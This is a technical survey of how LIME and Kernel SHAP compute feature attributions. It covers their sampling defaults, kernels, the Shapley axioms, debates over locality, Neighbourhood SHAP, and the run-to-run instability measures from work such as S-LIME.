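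3. It paints every superpixel that is off with that superpixel's own mean colour, unless the user chooses another colour. (The paper used grey.)
4. It weights the masks with the same cosine distance and kernel as for text, but without the factor of 100, and with a width of 0.25.

LIME uses 1,000 masks by default, and the first is again the unaltered input. Replacing a patch with its average colour can hide an important feature. If a model relies on a patch of plain blue sky, the replacement hardly changes it, so the patch's coefficient can be close to zero, as Garreau and Mardaoui warn.

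### Tables

The paper's experiments cover text and images, and the version for tables exists only in the code. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes that version for numerical columns. The code divides each column into four bins at its quartiles in the training data. For every sampled row, it picks one bin per column uniformly at random, then draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution with the bin's mean and variance. The mask has a one where the sampled bin matches the explained input's bin and a zero elsewhere.

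A one therefore means only that the sampled value is in the same quartile as the original. If a patient is 52 and the bin runs from 45 to 60, a row with age 46 still counts as keeping the patient's age. So even a mask of all ones does not usually reproduce the original prediction, and the value function differs from that of a standard Shapley calculation.

Here the distance is Euclidean, so a mask with $s$ mismatches is at distance $\sqrt{s}$ and has weight $\exp(-s/2\nu^2)$. LIME's API reference gives the default width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, so $\nu = 0.75\sqrt{d}$. Some sources give it as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which is 15% wider. With the documented width, a row in which nothing matches still has a weight of 0.41, so this kernel is much flatter than the other two.

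The code draws values for categorical columns without binning, at the frequencies in the training data, so a category that 90% of rows share matches 90% of the time. The columns then have different sampling probabilities, and two columns with identical roles in the model can get different coefficients.

### The defaults side by side

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a feature stays | varies with the number of deletions | 1/2 | 1/4 for a quartile bin |
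| Removed feature becomes | nothing | mean colour of the superpixel | a value from another bin |
| Distance | cosine × 100 | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | $0.75\sqrt{d}$ |
| Masks | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Features in the explanation | 10 | up to 100,000, so all | 10 |
| Final ridge penalty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intercept | yes | yes | yes |

Using a width from one column of this table in another is an easy mistake, and it can change the weights drastically. With a width of 25, the image kernel gives every mask a weight above 0.999, so it has practically no effect. With a width of 0.25, the text kernel gives a weight of about three millionths to a 40-word text that has lost a single word. The original text is then the only row with any real weight, and a regression cannot estimate the effects of individual words from that row alone.

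Other packages have their own defaults. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper around the original tabular explainer, uses a width of 25 for tables. With ten columns, the largest possible distance is 3.2, so the lowest weight is 0.99. Xplique's LIME uses 150 samples, a ridge penalty of 2 and a width of 45. Interpreto perturbs text with probability 0.5, as the original does for images, and draws only 100 perturbations. Published results labelled only "LIME" could therefore come from quite different fits.

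### The sampler is already a weighting

If the sampler draws a mask $z$ with probability $P(z)$, the mask appears in about $nP(z)$ of the $n$ rows, each with weight $\pi(z)$. Its squared error therefore has a total weight of about $nP(z)\pi(z)$ in the sum. With many samples, the fit depends on the sampler and the kernel only through the product $P(z)\pi(z)$, the mask's effective weight.

With a flat kernel, each sampler alone gives a weighting from the game-theory results. The image sampler makes all masks equally likely, which gives Banzhaf values. The table sampler is equivalent to flipping a biased coin with $p = 1/4$. The text sampler makes all sizes below $d$ equally likely, as does drawing a new $p$ for every mask, so its size shares are proportional to $t(d-t)$.

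The text sampler therefore does part of the Shapley kernel's work. It gives each mask of size $t$ a probability of

$$\frac{1}{d\binom{d}{t}},$$

and the Shapley kernel has the same binomial coefficient in its denominator. To complete the Shapley weights, LIME's kernel would have to be proportional to $1/[t(d-t)]$, which is high at both ends. It instead rises steadily with the number of words kept.

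Text and images make a clean comparison, because they share a kernel and, after rescaling, a bandwidth. With four features, the default settings produce these shares:

| Features kept | Text: masks drawn | Text: effective weight | Images: masks drawn | Images: effective weight | Tables: masks drawn | Tables: effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | under 0.1% | 6% | under 0.1% | 32% | 25% |
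| 1 | 25% | 9% | 25% | 7% | 42% | 41% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 38% | 38% | 21% | 26% |
| 3 | 25% | 58% | 25% | 43% | 5% | 7% |
| 4 | one row | under 0.1% | 6% | 12% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The table version's effective weights run against the idea of a local fit. Its kernel favours rows close to the explained input, but the sampler rarely produces them. The mask with no matches has 33 times the effective weight of the mask in which everything matches. Because each mismatch multiplies the weight by the same factor, the effective weights are again those of a biased coin, with

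$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}}.$$

This is 0.29 for four columns and approaches 1/4 as the number of columns grows.

These differences can change how features rank. For a model structured like the spam filter, the gap between features 1 and 2 would approach −5.4 with the text settings, −3.4 with the image settings and +4.9 with the table settings, while the Shapley gap is −1.

The versions differ more as features are added. With 100 features, the average mask, weighted by effective weight, keeps about 70 features in the text version, 51 in the image version and 25 in the table version. The image kernel has little effect because 96% of the sampled masks keep between 40 and 60 superpixels, and its weight only rises from 0.34 to 0.67 across that range. A mask with a single superpixel missing has a probability of $100/2^{100}$, so in practice it never occurs.

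### The intercept and the ridge penalty

All three versions pass their masks, outputs and weights to the same fitting routine. It runs a ridge regression, which minimises the weighted squared error plus a penalty. The penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients multiplied by a constant, which is 1 by default.

The paper writes the surrogate without an intercept, which would force it to predict zero when every feature is removed. The code fits an intercept and leaves it out of the penalty. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula includes it in the penalty, but this makes little difference with thousands of masks. The fit does not require the coefficients to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ or the surrogate to match the prediction it explains. In the text version, the full text is normally one of 5,000 rows in the fit.

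A blog post in the LIME repository uses the coefficients to estimate how removing words changes a prediction. A classifier gives a text a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Removing both should leave $0.57 - 0.14 - 0.12 = 0.31$, and the post reports that the model's output is close to this. The subtraction starts from the model's prediction for the full text, which may differ from the surrogate's, and assumes that the two words do not interact.

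Mardaoui and Garreau argue that the penalty hardly matters at the default settings, because the error term grows with the number of masks and the penalty only with the number of features. In a rough calculation for an image with 100 superpixels, the weights of the 1,000 masks sum to about 500, and the penalty shrinks the coefficients by less than 1%. But the penalty stays at 1 when the user narrows the kernel. At a width of 0.1, the weights sum to only about 20, and the coefficients shrink by about a sixth. Narrowing the kernel to get a more local explanation therefore also makes the attributions smaller.

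### What feature selection does to the coefficients

To enforce the limit of $K$ features, the paper selects them with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits by least squares. The code offers the lasso as an option, but its default method depends on $K$. If $K$ is six or fewer, it adds features one at a time, choosing whichever improves the fit most. If $K$ is larger, it fits all the features with a small penalty of 0.01 and keeps the $K$ with the largest coefficients. In either case, it then fits the final ridge regression to only the selected features.

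In the text version this last step can distort even an additive model, for which all weightings agree when every feature stays in the fit. The reason is that the text sampler makes words disappear together. If a mask lacks one word, it probably comes from a draw with many deletions, so it probably lacks any other given word too. In a 100-word text with the default kernel, the presence of one word has a correlation of about $\rho = 0.19$ with the presence of another. When the refit drops a word, the selected words pick up part of its effect. If the dropped words contribute $C$ in total, each selected coefficient changes by

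$$\frac{\rho\, C}{1 + (K-1)\rho},$$

which is about 7% of $C$ when $K = 10$.

If a model adds one point for each of the 100 words in a text, every Shapley value is 1. By default, text LIME keeps only ten words in the fit and gives each a coefficient of about 7.3. More samples would not correct this. The example is extreme, since in most texts many words contribute little and positive and negative contributions partly cancel. The problem largely disappears for images and numerical tables because their samplers switch features independently. For text, keeping all 100 words in the fit brings each coefficient back to about 1, and the list can then be shortened for display.

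## 2016 to 2017: Kernel SHAP replaces LIME's weights

In 2016, the year LIME appeared, Lundberg and Lee showed which kernel, error measure and penalty make its fit return Shapley values, in the workshop paper *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. The kernel was the weighting that Charnes and colleagues had published in 1988. Lundberg and Lee found that earlier result only later and credited it in a footnote to the full paper at NeurIPS 2017. In the workshop paper, they called the attributions "expectation Shapley values". In the full paper, they renamed them SHAP values (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and called the regression that estimates them Kernel SHAP.

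### What the two theorems establish

The 2017 paper groups together six methods whose explanations are linear functions of the mask, LIME among them, and sets three conditions for such a method:

- Local accuracy: the surrogate's output for the full mask equals the model's prediction.
- Missingness: a feature already absent from the explained input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every mask, its attribution doesn't fall.

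The first theorem, based on a 1985 result by the game theorist Peyton Young, is that only Shapley values have all three properties. Lundberg and Lee conclude that any other method in the group must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

LIME violates both local accuracy and consistency with its default text settings. On the spam filter $7z_1 + 24z_2z_3z_4$, its coefficients approach 1.8 for word 1 and 7.3 for each phrase word, with an intercept of −6.9. The surrogate therefore predicts about 17 for the full message, which the filter scores 31, so local accuracy fails. Consistency fails when the filter is reduced to $24z_2z_3z_4$. Word 1 then has no effect on any mask, just as in a filter that scores every message 0, so consistency requires word 1 to have the same attribution in both filters. LIME gives it about −5.2 in the reduced filter and 0 in the constant one.

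The theorem needs a correction because it omits symmetry, which Young's result also assumes. Lundberg and Lee argued that consistency makes symmetry redundant, but Van Batenburg (2025) gives a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. A simple counterexample is a rule that adds the words in a fixed order and credits each with how much it raises the score when added. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, word 4 gets all 24 points of the phrase. This rule meets all three conditions but isn't the Shapley value. The theorem holds once symmetry is restored, as in the workshop paper's list of axioms.

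It also assumes that somebody has already chosen the value function, as Sarpong and Commey stress. Lundberg and Lee choose the model's expected output given the values of the kept features. This expectation is hard to compute, so in practice they treat the features as independent and replace the missing ones with values from a background data set, regardless of the kept values.

The second theorem gives the settings under which LIME's objective returns Shapley values. The error measure is squared error, which LIME already uses, but computed over all masks instead of a sample. The complexity penalty is zero, and the kernel is the Shapley kernel, which gives every mask size an equal share of the weight.

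A reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's submission found its proof incomplete. The proof relied partly on a computer check with up to ten inputs, and the code seemed to compare the two sets of values for only one model, although the claim covers all models. Revisions satisfied the reviewer, but van Batenburg found gaps in the published proof and wrote out a full one. These problems do not cast doubt on the result, which follows from the size-share formula.

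### Infinite weights in code

A program can't use the infinite weights that the Shapley kernel gives the empty and full masks, so Lundberg and Lee recommend eliminating two unknowns before fitting. Telesens' *Kernel SHAP* (2020), a blog post, works through the algebra. The intercept is $v(\emptyset)$, and because the sum of the coefficients is also known, the last one follows from the others:

$$b_d = v(N) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i<d} b_i .$$

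Substituting both into the surrogate and moving the known terms to the left gives

$$v(z) - v(\emptyset) - z_d\,[v(N) - v(\emptyset)] \;\approx\; \sum_{i<d} b_i\,(z_i - z_d).$$

This is an ordinary weighted regression with $d-1$ unknowns and no intercept. For the spam filter, it has three unknowns and fourteen masks. The fit gives 7, 8 and 8 for words 1 to 3, and the constraint then gives 8 for word 4.

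Some programs use a large finite weight instead. A demonstration notebook for the SHAP library uses 10,000, and *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for R and Python, suggests a million. The weights of the empty and full masks don't affect the gaps between features, so the only error is in the total. With a weight of 10,000, the spam filter's attributions add up to 30.9997. (The notebook compares its results with the library's on a linear function. Every weighting gives the same coefficients there, so the agreement doesn't test the kernel.)

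Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, implements Kernel SHAP as a subclass of LIME. It removes the penalty and moves the kernel into the sampler, which draws a mask size $t$ with probability proportional to $1/[t(d-t)]$ and then a random mask of that size. Every sampled mask has weight 1, and the empty and full masks each appear once with a weight of a million. That weight is large enough for a few thousand samples, but with a million samples the spam filter's attributions would add up to about 30 instead of 31.

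The SHAP library itself departs from the theorem because, according to its documentation, it has kept only ten features by default since version 0.47.0. For the 100-word text in which every word adds one point, the library still makes the attributions add up to 100, so the ten selected words average 10 points each. That is further from the Shapley value of 1 than text LIME's 7.3. Anyone using Kernel SHAP to check LIME on a long text can avoid this error by switching the selection off first.

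### The tree experiments

Both papers test the methods on two decision trees, explaining one input for each. The dense tree uses all 10 of its features, and the sparse tree uses 3 of 100. The experiment compares three estimates:

- regression with the Shapley kernel, using a lasso to select features and then correcting for its shrinkage
- the average marginal contribution over randomly sampled feature orders
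- LIME, run with its public code.

Lundberg and Lee repeated each estimate 200 times at every sample size and plotted the 10th to 90th percentile range. Regression gave more accurate Shapley values than sampled feature orders for the same number of model calls. It estimates all the coefficients jointly, so each model output contributes to every feature's estimate, whereas the sampling method estimates each feature separately.

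LIME's attributions differed from both. On the sparse tree, the effects differed noticeably in size. On the dense tree, some effects had the opposite sign, so a user would have concluded from LIME that a feature lowered the prediction when its Shapley value was positive, or the reverse.

The workshop paper attributes these differences to the kernel, but the experiment shows only that two programs can disagree about a sign, without isolating the cause. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that Kernel SHAP, unlike tabular LIME, doesn't discretise the columns. If LIME's code ran with its usual settings for tables, it also replaced removed features by a different rule, and so fitted a different value function.

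The weights alone can reverse an attribution's sign. Suppose word 1 of the spam filter adds 3 points instead of 7. Its Shapley value is 3. Text LIME, given the same outputs on the same masks, approaches a coefficient of about −2.2, because it subtracts the same 5.2 points as before. Results from two trees with one input each don't establish how often this happens in practice.

### Do people divide credit as Shapley values do?

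For the 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to explain two simple models. In the first, a patient's sickness score is 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the second, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together they win a dollar for each correct answer by the top scorer. Fifty-two people divided the $5 among the men. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through a neural network.

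By symmetry, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. The first two men share the first $4 equally and the best man gets the fifth dollar, so the three men get $3, $2 and nothing.

With the image version's sampler and kernel, LIME gives each of the patient's symptoms a coefficient of about −3. This correctly describes what happens near the input, because removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5. The participants had a different task, which was to assign credit for the output, the problem Shapley values solve. The study is therefore evidence that people's idea of a fair division resembles Shapley's, at least with two or three inputs. It can't show that SHAP helps people predict what a model will do, because the participants weren't asked to make predictions.

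The reviewer who questioned the proof also wrote that the cases "have been chosen to favor SHAP", and offered one where intuition might disagree with SHAP. In this example, a filter in a neural network outputs zero unless an image matches some pattern well enough. When the output is zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may still give positive values to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative values to the rest.

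In a final test on handwritten digits, Lundberg and Lee used each method to choose 20% of the pixels to mask to try to turn an 8 into a 3. They measured the change in the log odds over 20 random images. LIME and SHAP each had 50,000 samples, and LIME treated single pixels as features. Methods closer to Shapley values did better. The test measured an effect on the model, but only for one network and one kind of change.

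### The dispute over locality

LIME's kernel falls with distance from the explained input, while the Shapley kernel is symmetric, giving high weight to masks that keep few words as well as to those that keep many. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, a 2021 paper, describes this as the difference between the two methods. In a 40-word text, the Shapley kernel gives equal weight to a mask that keeps one word and a mask that removes one, while LIME's text kernel gives the second about 290 times the weight of the first. A text reduced to one word is hardly in the neighbourhood of the original, so it is unclear in what sense a fit with Shapley weights is local.

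*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) illustrates the objection with a model that switches between two linear formulas. Suppose a model predicts a café's sales from temperature on weekdays and from rainfall at weekends, and that the features are independent. On a Tuesday the model ignores rainfall, yet rainfall gets a nonzero Shapley value. In half of all arrival orders, rainfall comes before the day of the week, when the day is still random and has a 2/7 chance of being at the weekend. Rainfall therefore gets one seventh of its weekend effect.

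The usual reply is that Shapley values are meant to divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features, not to describe the model's behaviour near the input. The baseline may be far from that input. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula for the Shapley value is $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, where $w_i$ is the feature's slope. A patient of average age gets zero for age, however steep the slope, because age does not move this patient's prediction away from the average one. The effect of being a year older is given by the slope itself.

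On this view, dependence on distant inputs is useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers models that are constant within each cell of a grid. SHAP values depend on the outputs in other cells, so knowing them narrows down what the model can be doing there. This fails when real data occupy only a thin part of the input space, because someone could then alter the model elsewhere to produce any SHAP values they liked without changing its predictions on real data.

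The reply seems right about what Shapley values are for, but it doesn't answer the café owner's question. LIME isn't a reliable way to answer it either. Amoukou and Brunel find that LIME also doesn't reliably identify the features such a model uses. This is because LIME's kernel for tables measures distance between masks, and inputs can be far apart even when their masks are close.

*On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) shows the consequence with a model whose output is $2x_2^2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. With $x_2$ fixed at 2 and replacement values drawn from a standard normal distribution, the Shapley value of feature 1 is 3.75 whenever $x_1$ is positive and −3.75 otherwise. Feature 1 therefore gets the same value at $x_1 = 2$ as at $x_1 = 0.01$, where a tiny decrease would change the output from 8 to −4. Tabular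 LIME's attribution is also constant on each side of $x_1 = 0$.

The alternative of fitting a straight line to the model's outputs near the input can give an attribution the wrong sign. When $x_1$ is between −0.4 and 0, the neighbourhood includes points across the boundary, so the line gives feature 2 a clearly positive attribution even though that feature lowers the output there.

LIME gives nearly full masks the most weight, which can hide a feature's influence. In a supplement, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explain a model that outputs $x_3$ if either $x_1$ or $x_2$ exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. All three features equal 1.001, and replacement values are drawn uniformly between −2 and 2.

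| Attribution of | LIME | SHAP | Neighbourhood SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.028 | 0.090 | 0.063 |
| $x_2$ | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| $x_3$ | 0.624 | 0.819 | 0.079 |

Removing feature 1 alone doesn't change the output, because feature 2 still satisfies the rule, and LIME assigns almost no credit to either. But each is only 0.001 above its threshold, so lowering both slightly would change the output to zero. SHAP assigns them more credit because it also counts masks in which the other feature is already removed. It still assigns feature 3 nine times as much credit as either.

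### Neighbourhood SHAP

The method in the last column, which Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose, keeps the Shapley kernel and changes the value function. Standard SHAP fills in removed features from background rows $r^{(1)}, \ldots, r^{(L)}$ and averages the outputs equally. Neighbourhood SHAP gives more weight to rows that resemble the explained input:

$$v_\sigma(S) = \frac{\sum_l w_l\, f\bigl(x_S, r^{(l)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_l w_l}, \qquad w_l = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D\bigl(x_{\bar S}, r^{(l)}_{\bar S}\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

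$D$ is the distance between the row and the input on the removed features. Like LIME's formula, this one has a bandwidth, but it acts on data values instead of masks. The results are still Shapley values, so all the axioms hold, but the attributions now sum to the difference between the prediction and a local average. In the boundary example, feature 1's attribution shrinks as $x_1$ moves away from zero.

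On a bike-rental data set, standard SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution for a hot day (scaled temperature 0.82, against a median of 0.50), while Neighbourhood SHAP with a narrow bandwidth gave it a negative one. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explain the difference by saying that warmth brings out cyclists until it gets too hot. Temperature has a correlation of 0.47 with rentals overall and −0.08 among days of similar temperature. The second correlation supports their explanation only weakly, and it describes the data, not the model.

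A better test measures how well the surrogate predicts the model's outputs near the explained input. Over 400 runs on each of several data sets, surrogates fitted with narrow bandwidths had significantly lower error in small neighbourhoods than those fitted with wide ones. The advantage was smaller with more features, which Ghalebikesabi and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of measuring meaningful distances in many dimensions.

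Nearby replacement values also produce more realistic inputs, which makes the method harder to fool. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues built a model that predicts reoffending from race alone when an input looks real, and from an unrelated column when the input looks like one an explainer generated. For ten randomly chosen people, the unrelated column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race got a larger share of the attribution than under Kernel SHAP.

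This method requires choosing another bandwidth. If the bandwidth is very wide, the method is ordinary SHAP. If it is very narrow, the replacement values are almost the original values, so every attribution approaches zero, and the estimates become noisy in regions with little data. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths, which needs no further model calls because only the weights $w_l$ change.

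## 2018 to 2023: why LIME's answers change from run to run

On the spam filter $7z_1 + 24z_2z_3z_4$, text LIME might give word 1 a coefficient of 1.6 in one run and 2.0 in the next because each run draws new masks. With the default 5,000 masks, the coefficient has a standard deviation of about 0.2 around its limit of 1.8. The Shapley value is 7, which is 5.2 above that limit. Using four times as many masks would halve the sampling noise but leave this systematic difference unchanged.

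### Interactions create the noise

The filter always gives the same score to the same masked message, so the only thing that varies between runs is how often each mask turns up. To see how this affects the coefficients, write $u = (1, z_1, \ldots, z_d)^\top$ for a mask with a leading 1 for the intercept. Let $\beta$ be the limit coefficients, $\hat\beta$ the coefficients from one run, and $e = v(z) - u^\top\beta$ the part of the output that the limit surrogate misses. Without the ridge penalty, weighted least squares on $n$ masks gives

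$$\hat\beta - \beta = \Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \pi_j u_j u_j^\top\Bigr)^{-1} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \pi_j u_j e_j .$$

As $n$ grows, the matrix in brackets settles to its average, $A = E[\pi u u^\top]$. The second sum averages zero, because that is the condition that defines $\beta$, and it varies around zero with covariance $B/n$, where $B = E[\pi^2 e^2 u u^\top]$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, A^{-1} B A^{-1}.$$

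This formula depends on the model only through $e^2$. If $v$ is additive, $e$ is zero on every mask, so any set of masks large enough to determine the coefficients gives them exactly. Interactions make $e$ nonzero, so with fixed replacement values they cause all the noise.

For the image sampler with a flat kernel, the formula gives every coefficient a standard deviation of $2s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the root-mean-square residual. The squared errors of the best equal-weight fit to the spam filter sum to 576 over sixteen masks, so $s = 6$. With 1,000 masks, the standard deviation is 0.38.

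Word 1 has this much noise too, although it takes part in no interaction. If a run draws the complete phrase more often with word 1 than without it, LIME assigns some of the phrase's 24 points to word 1. With unlimited samples, word 1 would score 7 and each phrase word 6, but the gap has a standard deviation of 0.54 across runs, so word 2 scores higher than word 1 in about 3% of them.

Tabular LIME has a second source of noise. It draws random values even for the columns it keeps, so the same mask produces different outputs. This variation ends up in the residual, so even an additive model gets noisy coefficients. If the residual has a standard deviation of 10 points, a sample of 5,000 rows gives each coefficient a standard deviation of about 0.33, including those for columns the model ignores. Garreau and von Luxburg usually ran tabular LIME 100 times on each input and plotted the spread.

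### Narrow kernels waste masks

A kernel that gives most masks almost no weight leaves the fit with few useful observations. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j \pi_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \pi_j^2},$$

which is $n$ if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single mask has all the weight. If the residuals are about the same size on all masks, the noise is roughly what $n_{\text{eff}}$ equally weighted masks would produce.

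Take an image with 100 superpixels, the default 1,000 masks and LIME's cosine distance:

| Kernel width | Weight of a mask with half the superpixels removed | Sum of all weights | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (default) | 0.50 | about 500 | about 970 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | about 21 | about 245 |
| 0.05 | 0.00000004 | about 1 | 1 |

The default kernel adds almost no noise compared with equal weights. At a width of 0.1, the noise is about twice what equal weights would give. At 0.05, the unaltered image, which is always the first row, has nearly all the weight, and the other 999 masks have a combined weight of less than 0.01.

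The ridge penalty then takes over. For independently switched features, the penalised coefficient is approximately the unpenalised one multiplied by

$$\frac{W s_z^2}{W s_z^2 + \lambda},$$

where $W$ is the sum of the weights, $s_z^2$ is the weighted variance of the feature's ones and zeros (about 1/4 here), and $\lambda$ is the penalty, 1 by default. This formula accounts for the shrinkage of about a sixth at a width of 0.1, and at 0.05 the factor is close to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg tested the other route to the same imbalance, raising the penalty. For a linear model and 5,000 rows, a penalty of 1 made no visible difference, while a penalty of 1,000 clearly pulled the coefficients towards zero.

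Shrinkage pulls the coefficients toward zero in every run, so averaging many short runs doesn't remove it as it would noise. One long run does remove it, unlike a systematic difference, because $W$ grows with the number of masks. Shrinkage can also make LIME look stable in coefficient size but unstable in ranking, because the coefficients are all near zero in every run and their order depends on the few masks that happened to fall closest to the original.

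### Proven sample sizes

Three papers by Garreau and co-authors prove that with enough masks LIME's coefficients come within any chosen distance $\epsilon$ of their limits, with probability at least $1-\eta$. All three leave out the ridge penalty. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, the sufficient numbers grow as follows, up to constants:

| Version | Sufficient number of masks |
|---|---|
| Tables, four bins | $d^7\, e^{2/\nu^2}\, c^{-4d}\, \log(8d/\eta)/\epsilon^2$, with $c = \tfrac14 + \tfrac34 e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$ |
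| Text | $d^9\, e^{10/\nu^2}\, \log(8d/\eta)/\epsilon^2$ |
| Images | $d^7\, e^{4/\nu^2}\, \log(8d/\eta)/\epsilon^2$ |

At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about $10^{69}$ for text and $10^{28}$ for images. The default width for tables grows with $\sqrt{d}$, which keeps the exponential factors small, but the constants are large. For a table with ten columns, the complete bound is about $3 \times 10^{20}$ rows for a total error below 0.1 with 95% probability.

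The covariance formula gives a requirement of about 2,600 rows for the same target, even if the surrogate explains none of the variation in the output. The bounds are sufficient conditions whose proofs allow for the worst case at each step, so they don't show that fewer masks would fail. Mardaoui and Garreau describe the number for long texts or narrow kernels as "unreasonably large". When Garreau and Mardaoui ran image LIME five times on a handwritten digit, 1,000 masks were enough to bring the coefficients close to their limits.

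The dependence on $\epsilon$ is realistic, however, because the covariance formula also implies that halving the error takes four times as many masks. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a bound with the same $1/\epsilon^2$ dependence for a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to continuous inputs.

### Measuring instability

An early and much-cited measurement addresses a slightly different problem. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, looked at how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. For an input $x$ with attributions $\phi(x)$, they searched the inputs $x'$ within a distance of 0.1 for the largest value of

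$$\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}.$$

"On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods" (2018) tested LIME and SHAP on random forests trained on standard tabular data sets. It searched for small changes to an input that would greatly change the explanation, with only 40 evaluations per search because both methods are slow. Some almost identical inputs received considerably different explanations. On handwritten digits, small perturbations affected the explanations from every method tested, LIME's most of all.

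This ratio mixes changes in the limit coefficients with sampling noise. Unless the random seed is fixed, the denominator shrinks as the two inputs get closer but the noise does not, so a search for the largest ratio will tend to find noise. For tabular LIME we can tell the two apart, because Garreau and von Luxburg show that the limit coefficients depend only on the bins the input falls into. Two inputs in the same bins have the same limits, so any difference between their explanations is noise. If one input crosses a quartile boundary, the limits can change completely.

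You can measure noise alone by rerunning LIME on the same input. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) defines two indices for this, both from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common, across all pairs of runs. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how often the 95% confidence intervals around each coefficient overlap between two runs.

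They tested the indices on loan data from several Italian financial institutions, covering 56,311 applicants, about 3% of whom were bad payers. The model was a gradient-boosted ensemble of trees with 20 features, and they ran LIME ten times per setting, keeping seven features. For one applicant, LIME gave consistent explanations when the kernel width and ridge penalty were well chosen, with the credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments as the top features. With poorly chosen values, the explanation changed on each call. Both indices took about ten seconds to compute on a laptop.

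The CSI can be high even when the estimates are imprecise, because their intervals are wide and overlap easily. The interval formula also treats the kernel weights as measures of each output's precision, as if distant masks had noisier residuals. In effect, it uses $n$ as the sample size where the covariance formula uses $n_{\text{eff}}$. In the image example with a kernel width of 0.1, these intervals would be too narrow by a factor of about two.

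Visani and colleagues also point out that LIME can be stable without matching the model closely. For example, fixing the random seed makes every rerun identical but makes no coefficient more accurate. They also discuss avoiding the randomness by fitting the surrogate to existing training rows near the input, but this may approximate the model badly where there are few such rows. By contrast, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) found LIME to be the least robust but most accurate method when it compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes models, whose true contributions are known.

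*OptiLIME* (2020), by three of the researchers who proposed the indices, uses the stability measurement to tune LIME's kernel width. It looks for the highest stability at which the surrogate still fits well enough, as measured by $R^2$. Changing the width changes the limit coefficients as well as the noise. In one text that Mardaoui and Garreau examined, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The criterion does not favour the width at which LIME comes closest to Shapley values.

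### Drawing masks until the order settles

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, keep LIME's kernel and use a statistical test to choose the number of masks. They address instability in the lasso, which adds features one at a time, each time picking the one most correlated with the surrogate's remaining error. If the two leading candidates are nearly tied, a new sample of masks can reverse their order and change every later step.

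Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the two leading correlations, and $\hat s^2/n$ the estimated variance of their difference. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > z_\alpha \sqrt{2\hat s^2/n},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the usual normal threshold. The 2 is there because the result has to hold in a second run, which has noise of its own. If the test fails, S-LIME calculates how many masks the observed gap would need to pass, draws them, and starts again. A gap half as large as required calls for four times as many masks.

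Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. They averaged it over every pair among 20 runs. In one test, they explained a random forest's diagnosis of a breast tumour from 30 measurements. In another, they explained a recurrent neural network's predictions of sepsis for two intensive-care patients from 600 features (25 measurements in each of 24 hours).

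| Features in the list | Tumour: LIME | Tumour: S-LIME | Patient 1: LIME | Patient 1: S-LIME | Patient 2: LIME | Patient 2: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

LIME had 1,000 samples throughout, a fifth of its default for tables, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the tumour and 100,000 for the patients. The comparison shows that more samples make the order of features more repeatable and that a test can determine when to stop sampling, but not that S-LIME does better than LIME with the same number of model calls.

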